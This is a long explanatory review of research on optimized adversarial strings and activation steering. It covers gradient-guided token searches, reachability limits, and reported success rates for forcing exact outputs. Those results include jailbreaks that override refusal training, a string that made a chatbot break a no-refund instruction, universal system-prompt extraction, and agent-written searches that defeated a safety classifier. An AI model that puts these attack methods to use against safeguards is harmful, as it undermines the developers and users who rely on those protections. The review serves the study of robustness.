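# Optimized adversarial prompts as evidence of how far prompts can control a language model

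## Prompts, activation steering and four things a prompt might reach

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt. Most people who use one can influence it only through that text. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also run an automated search that swaps pieces of a prompt in and out until the model prints a text chosen in advance or goes along with a request it would normally refuse. The resulting strings, called optimized strings, often look like gibberish. One that follows a user's request is usually called an adversarial suffix.

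The same researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the numbers inside the model while it runs, a technique called activation steering. Whether prompts can do everything that steering can matters in practice because an attacker with only a chat window can type any string but cannot change those numbers directly. If prompts can do as much, this attacker might also be able to cause any failure that steering exposes in the laboratory.

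### From a prompt to a text

A model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. In every layer an attention step brings information to each position from that position and the ones before it, and a small network (the MLP) then transforms each position's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as

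x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

Here xᵢ is an activation, the vector for token position i at a chosen layer. The activations at all token positions together make up the model's internal state at that layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Earlier positions affect the probabilities only through their influence on the final position, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

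Chat services usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give different replies. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, note that this makes the whole system deterministic, so each prompt has a single output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used greedy decoding while adding a vector of varying strength to a model's activations, so that only the strength could account for a difference between two outputs.

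After learning to predict text, chat models go through further training, called fine-tuning, in which developers train them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Refusal training works by shifting next-token probabilities, not by installing a rule or a filter. After a harmful request, the model becomes more likely to begin with an apology than with an answer. Anything that shifts those probabilities back, from outside the model or inside it, can undo the refusal.

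### Activation steering

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer, at every token position:

steered activation = natural activation + coefficient × steering vector, or x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + αv.

The coefficient α sets how strongly the vector shifts the activations, and a negative value shifts them in the opposite direction. The remaining layers then process the altered activations as usual, with the weights and prompt unchanged.

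The vector generally comes from comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a pair of prompts, one expressing a property such as love and the other its opposite, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Later work averages over many examples. Arditi and colleagues took the mean activation over 128 harmful instructions, subtracted the mean over 128 harmless ones, and called the result the refusal direction. When they added it at every position of one layer, chat models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the part of every activation lying along this direction, 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, largely stopped refusing harmful instructions.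 Removal differs slightly from the formula above because the amount subtracted depends on the activation.

"Natural activation" also needs some care, because once steering has begun, the model computes each new activation from earlier ones that the vector has already moved. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, build this into their definition, in which the activation at each position is computed from the steered history and the vector is then added. The same push therefore has different effects at different positions. Some methods push at only one position, but most that push at several use the same coefficient at each, according to Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*.

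### Four levels of reach

"A prompt can do what steering does" could mean any of four things.

- A next token: the prompt makes one chosen token the most probable continuation.
- An exact string: the prompt makes the model print a chosen sequence, token for token.
- A behaviour over many inputs: the model answers in German, or refuses, or flatters, whatever the user asks.
- An internal state: the prompt produces chosen activations at a chosen layer, at every position.

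A prompt that produces an exact string also produces its first token, but producing the first token doesn't guarantee the rest. Under greedy decoding, a twenty-token string requires the same prompt to make each token the most probable one after all those before it. Exact strings and behaviours are independent of each other. A model can answer every question in German without ever producing one particular sentence, and a prompt that forces one German sentence may leave the model answering the next question in English.

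The internal state is the most demanding level to match. If a prompt produces the same activations as a steered run at the chosen layer, at every position and as the reply grows, then every later layer computes the same results. The two runs therefore have the same probabilities at each step and produce the same greedy text, and if this holds for every input, their behaviour is the same too. The match has to hold at each new position because a prompt changes the layers below the chosen one and steering doesn't, so the two runs may differ there in ways that change the chosen layer's activations at the next token.

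This implication holds only for exact matches. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small error in the activations can change which one the model picks. In the thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for strings that imitate steered activations and found some that came close to the target but still failed to override a refusal. A string placed after the request also can't change the activations of the request's own tokens, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, whereas a vector added at every position does change them.

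However, matching the output does not determine the state. For example, a toy model could have two tokens, A and B, and activations of two numbers, the score of A followed by the score of B.

| Run | Activation | Greedy choice | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | (2, 1) | A | 27% |
| Prompt P, steered by (0, 2) | (2, 3) | B | 73% |
| Prompt Q, no steering | (0, 1) | B | 73% |

For this token, prompt Q has the same effect on the output as the steering vector. Both runs print B with the same probability, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores and B leads by 1 in both. But the activation is (2, 3) in the steered run and (0, 1) in the run with prompt Q, and this difference can affect later tokens. Suppose the toy model chooses its second token using the first number of the previous activation, printing A if that number is above 1 and B otherwise. The steered run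 then prints BA, and the run with prompt Q prints BB. Real models also use earlier activations, through attention in each layer.

The toy's small numbers allow two prompts to give identical probabilities by coincidence. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, argue that two different prompts do this with probability zero, even though the step from final activation to probabilities loses information. Different prompts do commonly share the same most probable token. Nikolaou and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about how a model is initialized and trained, that two different prompts almost surely leave different activations at the last position. So two different prompts with the same greedy answer almost surely reach it from different activations.

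Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, looked for the same gap between steering and a model's natural processing. They gave a Qwen model examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model examples of translating English into Spanish, with either correct or shuffled answers. A steering vector could restore much of the right behaviour after the shuffled examples. But the effective vector was 77 times as long for Qwen, and 26 times as long for Llama, as the median difference between the model's activations after correct and shuffled examples. When scaled down to natural size, the vectors did almost nothing. The experimenters had picked tasks and layers where steering worked well, so the result does not show how common it is for steering to need such long vectors. It does show that a steered model can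 give the right answer from a state far from the one a suitable prompt would have produced.

### One string for each input, or one for all

"For each input, some string works" is a much weaker claim than "one string works for all inputs", because it lets a search tailor a new string to each request instead of having to fix a universal string in advance.

A steering vector is a universal form of control, since the experimenter computes it once and adds it whatever the user types, but this doesn't guarantee that it works on every input. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a fixed vector's effect as depending on the activation it is added to, and the same is true in the toy model. If a third prompt gives (5, 1), adding (0, 2) gives (5, 3), and the model still prints A. A fair comparison tests one string and one vector on the same range of inputs, including inputs that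 weren't used to choose either.

Akar's strings for making models answer in German give an idea of how much less effective a string becomes when it has to work across prompts. With a separate string for each of 30 English prompts, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 87% of the time. A single string trained on 20 prompts together achieved 90% on those 20 and 73% on 30 new ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, the universal string's success rate barely dropped, at 97% on the new prompts. These samples are small, and the behaviour is very easy to elicit, since "Please answer in German" is itself a universal prompt that anyone can write. The hard cases are behaviours that a plain request does not produce, especially those that developers have trained a model to withhold.

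### Whether a prompt exists and whether a search finds it

A search can prove that a working prompt exists by finding one, but a failed search proves very little. Bhargava and colleagues state that the prompts their search found put a lower bound on the reachable set, which is all the outputs that some prompt can produce from a given context.

The reason for caution is that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, while Akar's standard search tries only 128,000 candidates, 512 in each of 250 steps. When he doubled the number of steps, the share of harmful requests on which the string overrode the refusal rose from 27% to 32% on one model and from 41% to 55% on another. With 22 requests per model, the smaller gain is a single extra success, but nothing suggests that the search had found all the strings that work.

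Hu and colleagues provide a clearer case, because they knew that a good prompt existed. They told a model in its hidden instructions to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone, scoring each candidate prompt by how well the model predicted the numbers when given that prompt (lower is better). The true instruction scored 0.410 and an empty prompt 0.523. A standard gradient-guided search reached 0.470, but in 20 attempts its gibberish prompts never named the animal and hardly changed the model's stated preference. Another method, which optimizes a prompt made of vectors that need not correspond to words and then has the model put it into words, scored 0.437 and named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A researcher with only the first method might have reported that no good prompt could be found.

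Results from vector prompts may not carry over to text. In Akar's tests, 20 freely adjustable vectors in place of a suffix made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 97% of the time at a moderate steering strength, compared with 53% for real tokens. Nobody can type those vectors into a chat window, and when Akar replaced each one with the nearest real token, the German disappeared completely. Real tokens might have done worse because no better string exists, or only because the search missed it. Search results alone cannot settle which, since ruling out every prompt takes a proof.

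### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, optimized strings show that prompts and steering control the same mechanisms in a model. Short strings can force next tokens that the model had rated very unlikely, and since searches find only some of the strings that work, prompts must reach further than anyone has measured. Several lines of theory also support this reading. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model both worked examples in a prompt and steering vectors as changes to what a model "believes" about the task, and fit both with one equation. Heyman and Vandeputte rewrite the effect of a prompt as steering whose strength varies from token to token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give conditions under which steering one token's activation changes the output of a single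 attention unit exactly as an added prompt token would, though they do not claim this for a whole model. Akar instead goes from vector to string and concludes that prompts can produce a steering vector's behaviour, with a loss that depends on the concept. People who hold this reading can accept that the internal states differ, because they would argue that users and evaluators see only text, so prompts that produce the same text give the same control.

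On the other reading, a forced output is weak evidence of lasting control, because the search needs to succeed only once, on one input, with a target fixed in advance. A good steering vector changes replies that nobody specified, on inputs that nobody chose, for as long as it is applied. Mishra and colleagues also prove that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations, and they warn against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that someone with only a chat window could do the same. People who hold this view can accept every forced output in the literature and still doubt that adversarial prompts produce behaviour that lasts through a long reply, across many inputs and over several turns.

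The evidence each side prefers does not quite address the other's claim. Rewriting prompts as steering shows that activation changes can imitate prompts, but the dispute is over whether prompts can imitate activation changes. A proof that no prompt reproduces a steered state rules out only the most demanding of the four levels; a prompt might still produce the same behaviour by another internal route, as prompt Q does in the toy model. The two sides disagree about whether one prompt, fixed in advance, can produce the same behaviour as one vector across many inputs and throughout long replies.

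## Searching for a prompt that forces a chosen token or string

Most searches for optimized strings use one family of methods, first used to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. The procedure is the same whether the target is harmless or harmful.

### How a gradient-guided search works

Suppose an experimenter wants a chat model to answer "What is the capital of France?" with the word "Tuesday", and may only add a few tokens after the question. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the experimenter starts from an arbitrary string and changes it one token at a time to make "Tuesday" more likely.

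For this it needs a measure of how far the current string is from success. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target:

L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | c, x) + log p(t₂ | c, x, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | c, x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

Here c is the fixed text (the question), x is the string the search can change, and t₁ to tₘ are the target's tokens. If the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is 0. With several target tokens, the loss depends on the probability of the whole sequence. If that probability exceeds one half, each token has a probability above one half at its own step, so greedy decoding produces the target exactly.

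The search also uses the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if the vectors entering the model moved slightly in any direction. Someone altering an image can follow the gradient directly by making each pixel a little lighter or darker. Text does not allow this, as *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) explains, because a token cannot change slightly. It can only give way to another token from the vocabulary. The gradient therefore serves as a guide to which swaps look promising. For each position i in the string and each possible replacement w, the search estimates

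change in loss ≈ (e(w) − e(xᵢ)) · g,

where e(w) is the vector with which the model represents token w, e(xᵢ) is the vector of the present token, and g is the gradient at that position. A single gradient calculation yields this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

As a made-up example, suppose each vector has two numbers. The current token has the vector (1, 0), the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the loss is 2.3.

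| Replacement | Its vector | Estimated change | Loss when the model runs on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| C | (3, −1) | +2.0 | not tried |

Based on the estimates, the search shortlists A and B and drops C. But the estimates are accurate only for very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. The search therefore runs the model on each shortlisted string and measures the actual loss. A had the best estimate but raises the loss, so the search keeps B. It then computes a new gradient from the new string and repeats these steps until the model produces the target or the computing budget runs out.

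AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) used gradients in this way to write prompts for answering factual questions and for classifying sentences as positive or negative. In 2023 Zou and colleagues extended it into the greedy coordinate gradient method and used it to make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse. A "coordinate" is one position in the string, and "greedy" means that the method keeps whichever swap works best at each step. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new search programs, counts more than 30 methods derived from greedy coordinate gradient.

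The same kind of search can also target a score instead of a text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used it to look for replies that get unusually high or low scores from a reward model, which rates replies during fine-tuning.

A search optimizes only what the loss measures, which can differ from what the experimenter intended. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) found strings that made a list of standard refusal phrases unlikely, but Llama-2 models kept refusing in imitation Shakespearean English. A low loss on a chosen text is good evidence about how likely the model is to produce that text, but much weaker evidence about the behaviour the text stands for.

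### Which next tokens a short prompt can reach

Bhargava and colleagues describe this kind of experiment in terms borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can move a system toward a desired state. The text already in place is the initial state x₀, and the prompt u is the control input. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some prompt makes the model produce y immediately afterwards. The reachable set R(x₀) contains every such output, and Rᵏ(x₀) contains those that a prompt of at most k tokens can produce. The definition excludes the trivial case in which the experimenter, rather than the model, writes y into the text.

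A model would be fully controllable if, from every initial state, its reachable set contained every possible token sequence. Nobody can check this, because there is no end to the sequences. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a statistical version. Given a dataset D of pairs, each an initial state and a desired output, a model is k-ε controllable on D if

Pr[y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε, for a pair (x₀, y) drawn from D.

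Prompts of at most k tokens can produce at least a fraction 1 − ε of the desired outputs. The value of ε depends on both the model and the dataset, so a model can look almost fully controllable on one set of targets and much less so on another.

Their experiment placed the prompt in front of passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of text from Wikipedia. A developer's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, usually go in the same position. The test covered only the first token after the passage. For each pair of passage and target token, the search began with one-token prompts and lengthened them step by step to ten tokens. The experiment used three open models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

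| Target for the next token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really follows in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model rated likeliest | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole likelihood ranking | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The figures near 97% are for easier targets. The actual next word in an encyclopedia article is often one the model already expects, so the prompt needs to change little. The 75 likeliest tokens are only about 0.1% of the 65,536 tokens in Falcon's vocabulary. The claim that a prompt can make a model print anything depends on the tokens drawn uniformly at random, most of which a model would almost never choose by itself. For these, the search succeeded less than half the time, on 616 pairs and a single model.

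Within that half, though, tokens from the bottom of the original ranking needed about as many prompt tokens as those from the top. Some of the least likely became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, so a very low probability doesn't guarantee that a short prompt can't force a token. Bhargava and colleagues also found that the share of unreached targets fell roughly exponentially with prompt length, at least for the actual next tokens and the 75 most likely tokens. This suggests that prompts longer than ten tokens, the longest they tried, would reach more targets.

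### What a failed search leaves open

A prompt that works proves that the target is reachable, but a person may not be able to type that prompt. A search manipulates tokens directly, and Geiping and colleagues point out that some token sequences, once written out as text, split into different tokens when the text is tokenized again. They reduced this problem by restricting most searches to ordinary keyboard characters. A sequence that changes in this way still shows how the model responds to the original tokens.

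A failed search proves that no prompt of a given length works only if it covered every possible prompt of that length. Bhargava and colleagues tried the entire vocabulary for one-token prompts, so a failure there proves that no single token works. For ten-token prompts, they tried about 26,000 of some 10⁴⁸ possibilities, so the 46.43% is only a lower bound.

*Claudini* shows how much a search can miss. Its test task was to force ten tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, using only a 15-token string. A solution is known to exist, because the string has room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. Even so, the strongest published search method had an average loss of 4.02 on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.45 after automated tuning. AI coding agents then wrote new search programs, mostly by recombining published ideas, and the best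 program by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.26.

Only one agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, noticed that it could start the search from the target. This gave a loss of 0.04, and the experimenters excluded it from the main comparison because they wanted better search methods. If they had not known in advance that a solution existed, the results of the published methods would have looked like evidence that no prompt can force most random targets.

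Akar's tests with freely adjustable vectors did not show whether a better string of real tokens existed. In the random-token task, a better string certainly exists, so the published searches failed to find it.

There is a way to draw a limited conclusion from not finding something. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, sample prompts at random from a chosen range and record a property of each reply, such as its length or how formal it is. They sort the possible values into N categories and ask how many samples they need before an absence means anything. Their answer is

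m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With at least m samples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every category produced by a share p or more of the prompts appears at least once. For ten categories with p and δ both at 5%, m is 104. If none of the 104 replies falls in a given category, an experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than one prompt in 20 would produce it.

Cheng and colleagues call such a category unreachable, but their formula doesn't support so strong a word. A random sample of sensible prompts would practically never include an optimized string, so the method gives good evidence about ordinary users but almost none about someone running a search. Their finding that current models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks" is therefore compatible with high success rates for optimized strings. They also use a stricter definition of control, under which a value is controllable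 only if it can be reached from every starting text.

### Forcing whole strings

Bhargava and colleagues left targets longer than one token to later work. Geiping and colleagues tested a variety of these longer targets, both harmless and unwelcome, mostly on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023 after extensive safety training. They used the greedy coordinate gradient method and gave the model a system prompt that made it especially inclined to refuse.

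For each string, they sampled 50 replies with the model's usual randomness and measured what share of the target text appeared in each reply as a continuous piece. The success rate is the average of these 50 shares. A score of 80% could mean that 40 replies contained the entire target and 10 contained none of it, or that all 50 contained four fifths of it. A score of 100% means that every reply contained the entire target. The measure doesn't account for whatever the model writes after the target, which can include an apology or a protest. Each figure below is for one string and one target, not an average over many targets of the same kind.

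| What the string had to produce | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A preselected 15-digit number | LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 100% |
| A false statement about who is president of the United States | LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 83.18% |
| A refund promise that the system prompt forbids | LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 100% |
| The same promise | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 41.18% |
| The same promise, using only tokens without letters | LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 9.75% |
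| A copy of whatever system prompt the model has received | LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 90.40% |

The number is the purest test of forcing an exact string, because its digits are neither a natural nor an unnatural reply. The model had a 0% chance of printing it without an optimized string, but printed it every time with a 256-token optimized string. Geiping and colleagues then varied the lengths of the number and the optimized string, and found that longer targets need longer optimized strings. Their data were noisy, but they thought the optimized string might have to grow faster than the target. If so, the model's maximum input length would limit how much text anyone could force.

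However, they warned that the relationship depends heavily on how good the search is. In *Claudini*, strings of 15 tokens came close to forcing ten random tokens, so some of the apparent difficulty of forcing longer texts in 2024 probably came from the limits of the search. The two experiments used different models and different surrounding text, and nobody has measured the relationship again with a stronger search.

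In the refund case, a string overrode explicit instructions. The model was playing a car dealer's customer-service chatbot, and its system prompt told it to refuse refunds whatever the complaint. A 64-token string after the customer's request made it promise a refund in every sample. Most of the other strings that Geiping and colleagues found for this target on the same model also scored 100%. The success rate on the 70-billion-parameter version was 41.18%, but with only one string per model, the lower rate could as easily come from a less successful search as from a more resistant model.

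Excluding letters from the search reduced the refund score to 9.75%. The same restriction did not lower the score when the target was a copy of the system prompt. There, a string without letters scored 80.24%, while two strings from the ordinary keyboard set scored 69.13% and 72.87%. Strings made only of Chinese characters could still make the model output a web address, although they were gibberish to a Chinese reader. So the kind of token that works depends on the target, and a search can succeed with tokens that have no visible connection to it. However, Geiping and colleagues could not get good results with strings made only of emoji or only of invisible characters.

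Unlike the other strings, the one that copies the system prompt has a target that changes with each system prompt. The search optimized a single string over a set of system prompts. The 90.40% was measured on system prompts not used in the search, with an added instruction never to reveal them. Similar strings worked less well on other models, reaching 61.84% on LLaMA-2-13b-chat and 40.23% on Vicuna-13b, a chat model that other developers built on LLaMA.

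This string is universal, and it comes closest in these experiments to forcing a behaviour over many inputs. The behaviour is simple, though, because language models readily copy text when asked, and the string only had to overcome an instruction not to. Geiping and colleagues also found universal strings of only 16 tokens that made the model end its turn immediately, whatever request came before, but the output these forced was a single token.

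They conclude that free text input to these models "allows almost any outcome". Their results strongly support this for short texts on chat models of that generation. But the conclusion generalizes from a limited list of targets, all of which are short fixed texts or single operations such as copying and stopping.

### Strings that work on one model only

In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) used forced outputs to identify the model behind a chat service. A company that suspects a service of running its model without permission can often only chat with the service. Gubri and colleagues proposed asking the service for a random number and adding a string optimized to make the company's model answer with a number chosen in advance. Other models should give some other number.

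They prepared 100 such strings for each of three open chat models and sampled ten answers per string. When the number had four digits, Llama-2-7B-chat gave it 95.2% of the time, Vicuna-7B 97.0% and Guanaco-7B 100%. With five digits the rates fell to 76.8%, 75.5% and 96.0%, in line with Geiping and colleagues' finding that longer targets are harder to force. At first the strings tended to contain the number in another form, such as a word or a Roman numeral, so Gubri and colleagues banned tokens connected with numbers.

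Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, gave the chosen number in less than 1% of cases. Strings that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never produced the number on the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model, even though the two had the same training data. Gubri and colleagues attribute this to "fragile input-output correlations" specific to one model.

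Separate searches succeeded on all three models that Gubri and colleagues searched, so a string's failure to carry over to another model does not show that no prompt can make that model produce the number. A plain instruction, such as a request to answer in German, works on most chat models because they have all learned what the words mean. A string that works on one model but fails on a larger model trained on the same data must depend on details of the weights that the training data does not determine.

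The failure to transfer was also partly by design. Gubri and colleagues banned number words and ran a long search on a single model, and both choices make a string more specific to that model. When they optimized strings on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together, the strings had success rates of 84.8% and 81.8% on those models. Without such deliberate steps, transfer varies. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) optimized strings on Mistral-7B to force an agreeable opening, but none worked on the Google Gemma models it tested.

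The strings' failure to transfer between models may be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that prompts and steering control the same mechanisms. Steering vectors don't transfer either, since two models can differ in the length of their activations and in what each direction represents. Llama-2-7B-chat still gave the chosen number at least 81% of the time at moderate randomness settings, but some changes to the system prompt made the strings unreliable. This is a more telling weakness, because a steering vector that lost its effect whenever a developer reworded the system prompt would not be considered a good one.

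### Searches on newer models

Bhargava, Geiping, Gubri and their respective colleagues ran their searches mainly on models from 2023. Later results are mixed and come mostly from attacks on safety training. The success rates below are not directly comparable because each study scored success differently.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues at Hydrox AI (2025) ran the greedy coordinate gradient method on three models, using a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful. The success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The rates were higher on requests for harmful code: 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model assesses for itself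 whether a request is harmful, and that this is harder to assess for code.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Their data can't separate size from other explanations, because the three models come from different developers and had different safety training, and only the largest reasons before answering. The search was also small, as they acknowledge, because a larger one would have taken too much computing time. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports results for two models of nearly equal size. With the same search and short target on 40 requests, the average final loss was 0.053 on Mistral-7B and 1.926 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was almost as large with 200 requests, so something other than size made the target much harder to force on the Llama model.

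The choice of search method matters at least as much as the choice of model. *Claudini* tested 33 existing methods on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a reasoning model that decides whether messages break a safety policy. The goal was to make the model classify harmful requests as safe. On 40 requests not used to develop the searches, the best existing method succeeded on 47.5%, and the best program written by an AI agent succeeded on 80%.

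The agents' programs also did well on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta's researchers trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it processes. The string had to make the model print one fixed word instead of following the user's harmless instruction. The best agent-written programs succeeded in every case, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. The agents had developed these programs on other models, with random tokens as targets.

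A low success rate from a standard search, such as the 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, is therefore weak evidence that a model resists forcing. A better search might still not have reached 80% on that model, because answering a request harmfully takes a whole reply, while passing it as safe takes only a short verdict. For short forced outputs, however, the evidence from 2026 agrees with the evidence from 2024, even on models that developers have hardened against such attacks.

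Some searches succeed without gradients or any meaningful text. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed the user's request and searched for meaningless token sequences that would by themselves make a model begin a harmful reply. Their method tries random swaps and keeps those that raise the target's probability. On four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, this took much longer strings and more attempts than adding a string to a request, but it still succeeded at a high rate. They interpret the strings as "natural backdoors" that arose during training, citing as support that the models assign such strings extremely low probability. This is weak support because almost any random sequence of tokens is improbable. The result does establish that a plain-language request helps the search but isn't necessary.

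All of these searches need the model's weights or at least the probability it assigns to the target, so the rates come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. An outsider who sees only a closed commercial model's replies can try strings found on other models. Gubri and colleagues' strings failed on the closed models they tried, but they had built them to fail on every model except one.

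## How much of a forced output the prompt itself supplies

A user can usually make a chat model print a paragraph by typing "repeat the following text" and pasting the paragraph in. The paragraph is then in the reachable set, although the user supplied every word of it. The same method would reproduce any reply from a steered model, once someone has that reply to paste. Showing that a prompt can produce a string therefore means little without counting the prompt's tokens and checking what they contain.

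### Copying

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model with public training data, to repeat the first 50 tokens of 6,000 Wikipedia entries. Half of the entries were in the training data, and the other half dated from after the training cutoff. The model reproduced 70.1% of the first group and 70.6% of the second, character for character. Because the rates were so similar, a correct copy isn't evidence that the model had memorized the passage. The experiment tried only one wording of the request, so a different wording might have produced the passages the model failed to copy.

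Copying breaks down on long texts. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, fine-tuned several models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was close to 100% on short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that varied by model. Below that length, copying can produce almost any string, but the prompt has to be slightly longer than the output. Prompts shorter than the output can't force every string, because there are fewer of them than possible outputs.

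### Counting prompts and outputs

Under greedy decoding from a fixed context, a model gives one output for each prompt, so there can't be more reachable outputs than prompts. There may be fewer, because two prompts can lead to the same output.

With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens, and shorter prompts add almost nothing to the total. There are Vⁿ possible strings of n tokens. So the share of n-token strings that prompts of at most k tokens can reach is at most about

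Vᵏ / Vⁿ = Vᵏ⁻ⁿ.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. With that vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts and 10⁹⁰ 20-token strings, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 10⁴⁵ of those strings. This limit holds for every model, and better search methods can't change it. It doesn't identify which strings are unreachable, because a given model might print any particular 20-token string after a one-token prompt.

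Random sampling loosens the limit only a little. One prompt can then lead to many outputs, but their probabilities add up to 1, so at most 100 strings can each have a probability of 1% or more. This raises the limit to about one string in 10⁴³. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for sampled text in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. If prompts can be at most 90% as long as the answer, then for any model and any question, once answers are long enough, some answer is improbable after every allowed prompt.

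The count covers only the part of the input that the searcher can change. Reusing text already in the context adds nothing to it, which explains how Geiping and colleagues could find one fixed string that made a model copy out whatever system prompt it had received.

### Why next tokens and predictable text are cheap

The counting argument is compatible with high success rates on single next tokens. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, and Bhargava and colleagues allowed prompts of up to ten tokens. That makes about 10⁴⁸ possible prompts, or roughly 10⁴³ for each token the search might have to force. There are enough prompts to force every token, so their 46% success rate on randomly drawn tokens reflects limits of the model or the search.

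Many forced strings are short enough that the prompt could specify them in full. A 15-digit number takes about 50 bits to specify. Geiping and colleagues forced one with a 256-token string, which can carry up to 3,800 bits, many times what is needed. The margin was much smaller in *Claudini*, which used 15 prompt tokens for ten random target tokens.

A prompt has to supply less information to force predictable text because the model supplies some of what is needed. Suppose that after the first four tokens of a 20-token sentence, the model rates each remaining token as the most likely next token. The prompt then has to force only the first four, which takes about 60 bits. For 20 random tokens, the model's predictions barely help, and the prompt has to specify all 300 bits. Training makes ordinary language far more common among the strings that short prompts can reach than it would be in a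 random draw, but it does not raise the limit on how many such strings there can be.

To measure this difference, Meyer and colleagues optimized between one and five freely adjustable vectors, because they considered a search over text prompts intractable, and checked whether greedy decoding then reproduced a target exactly. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors and was greater for passages from old books than for random tokens. The test used only 20 targets for each combination of vector count and target length, but it also included several other model families. The lengths don't carry over to text prompts, but the advantage of natural text probably does.

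Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured in bits how much control over the input an attack needs to force a chosen text. His attacks changed a model's activations directly and needed between 16 and 25 bits of control over the input for each bit of output. This ratio hardly varied across models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 100. Attacks on activations were much stronger than attacks on tokens, but a bit of control had about the same effect in either case.

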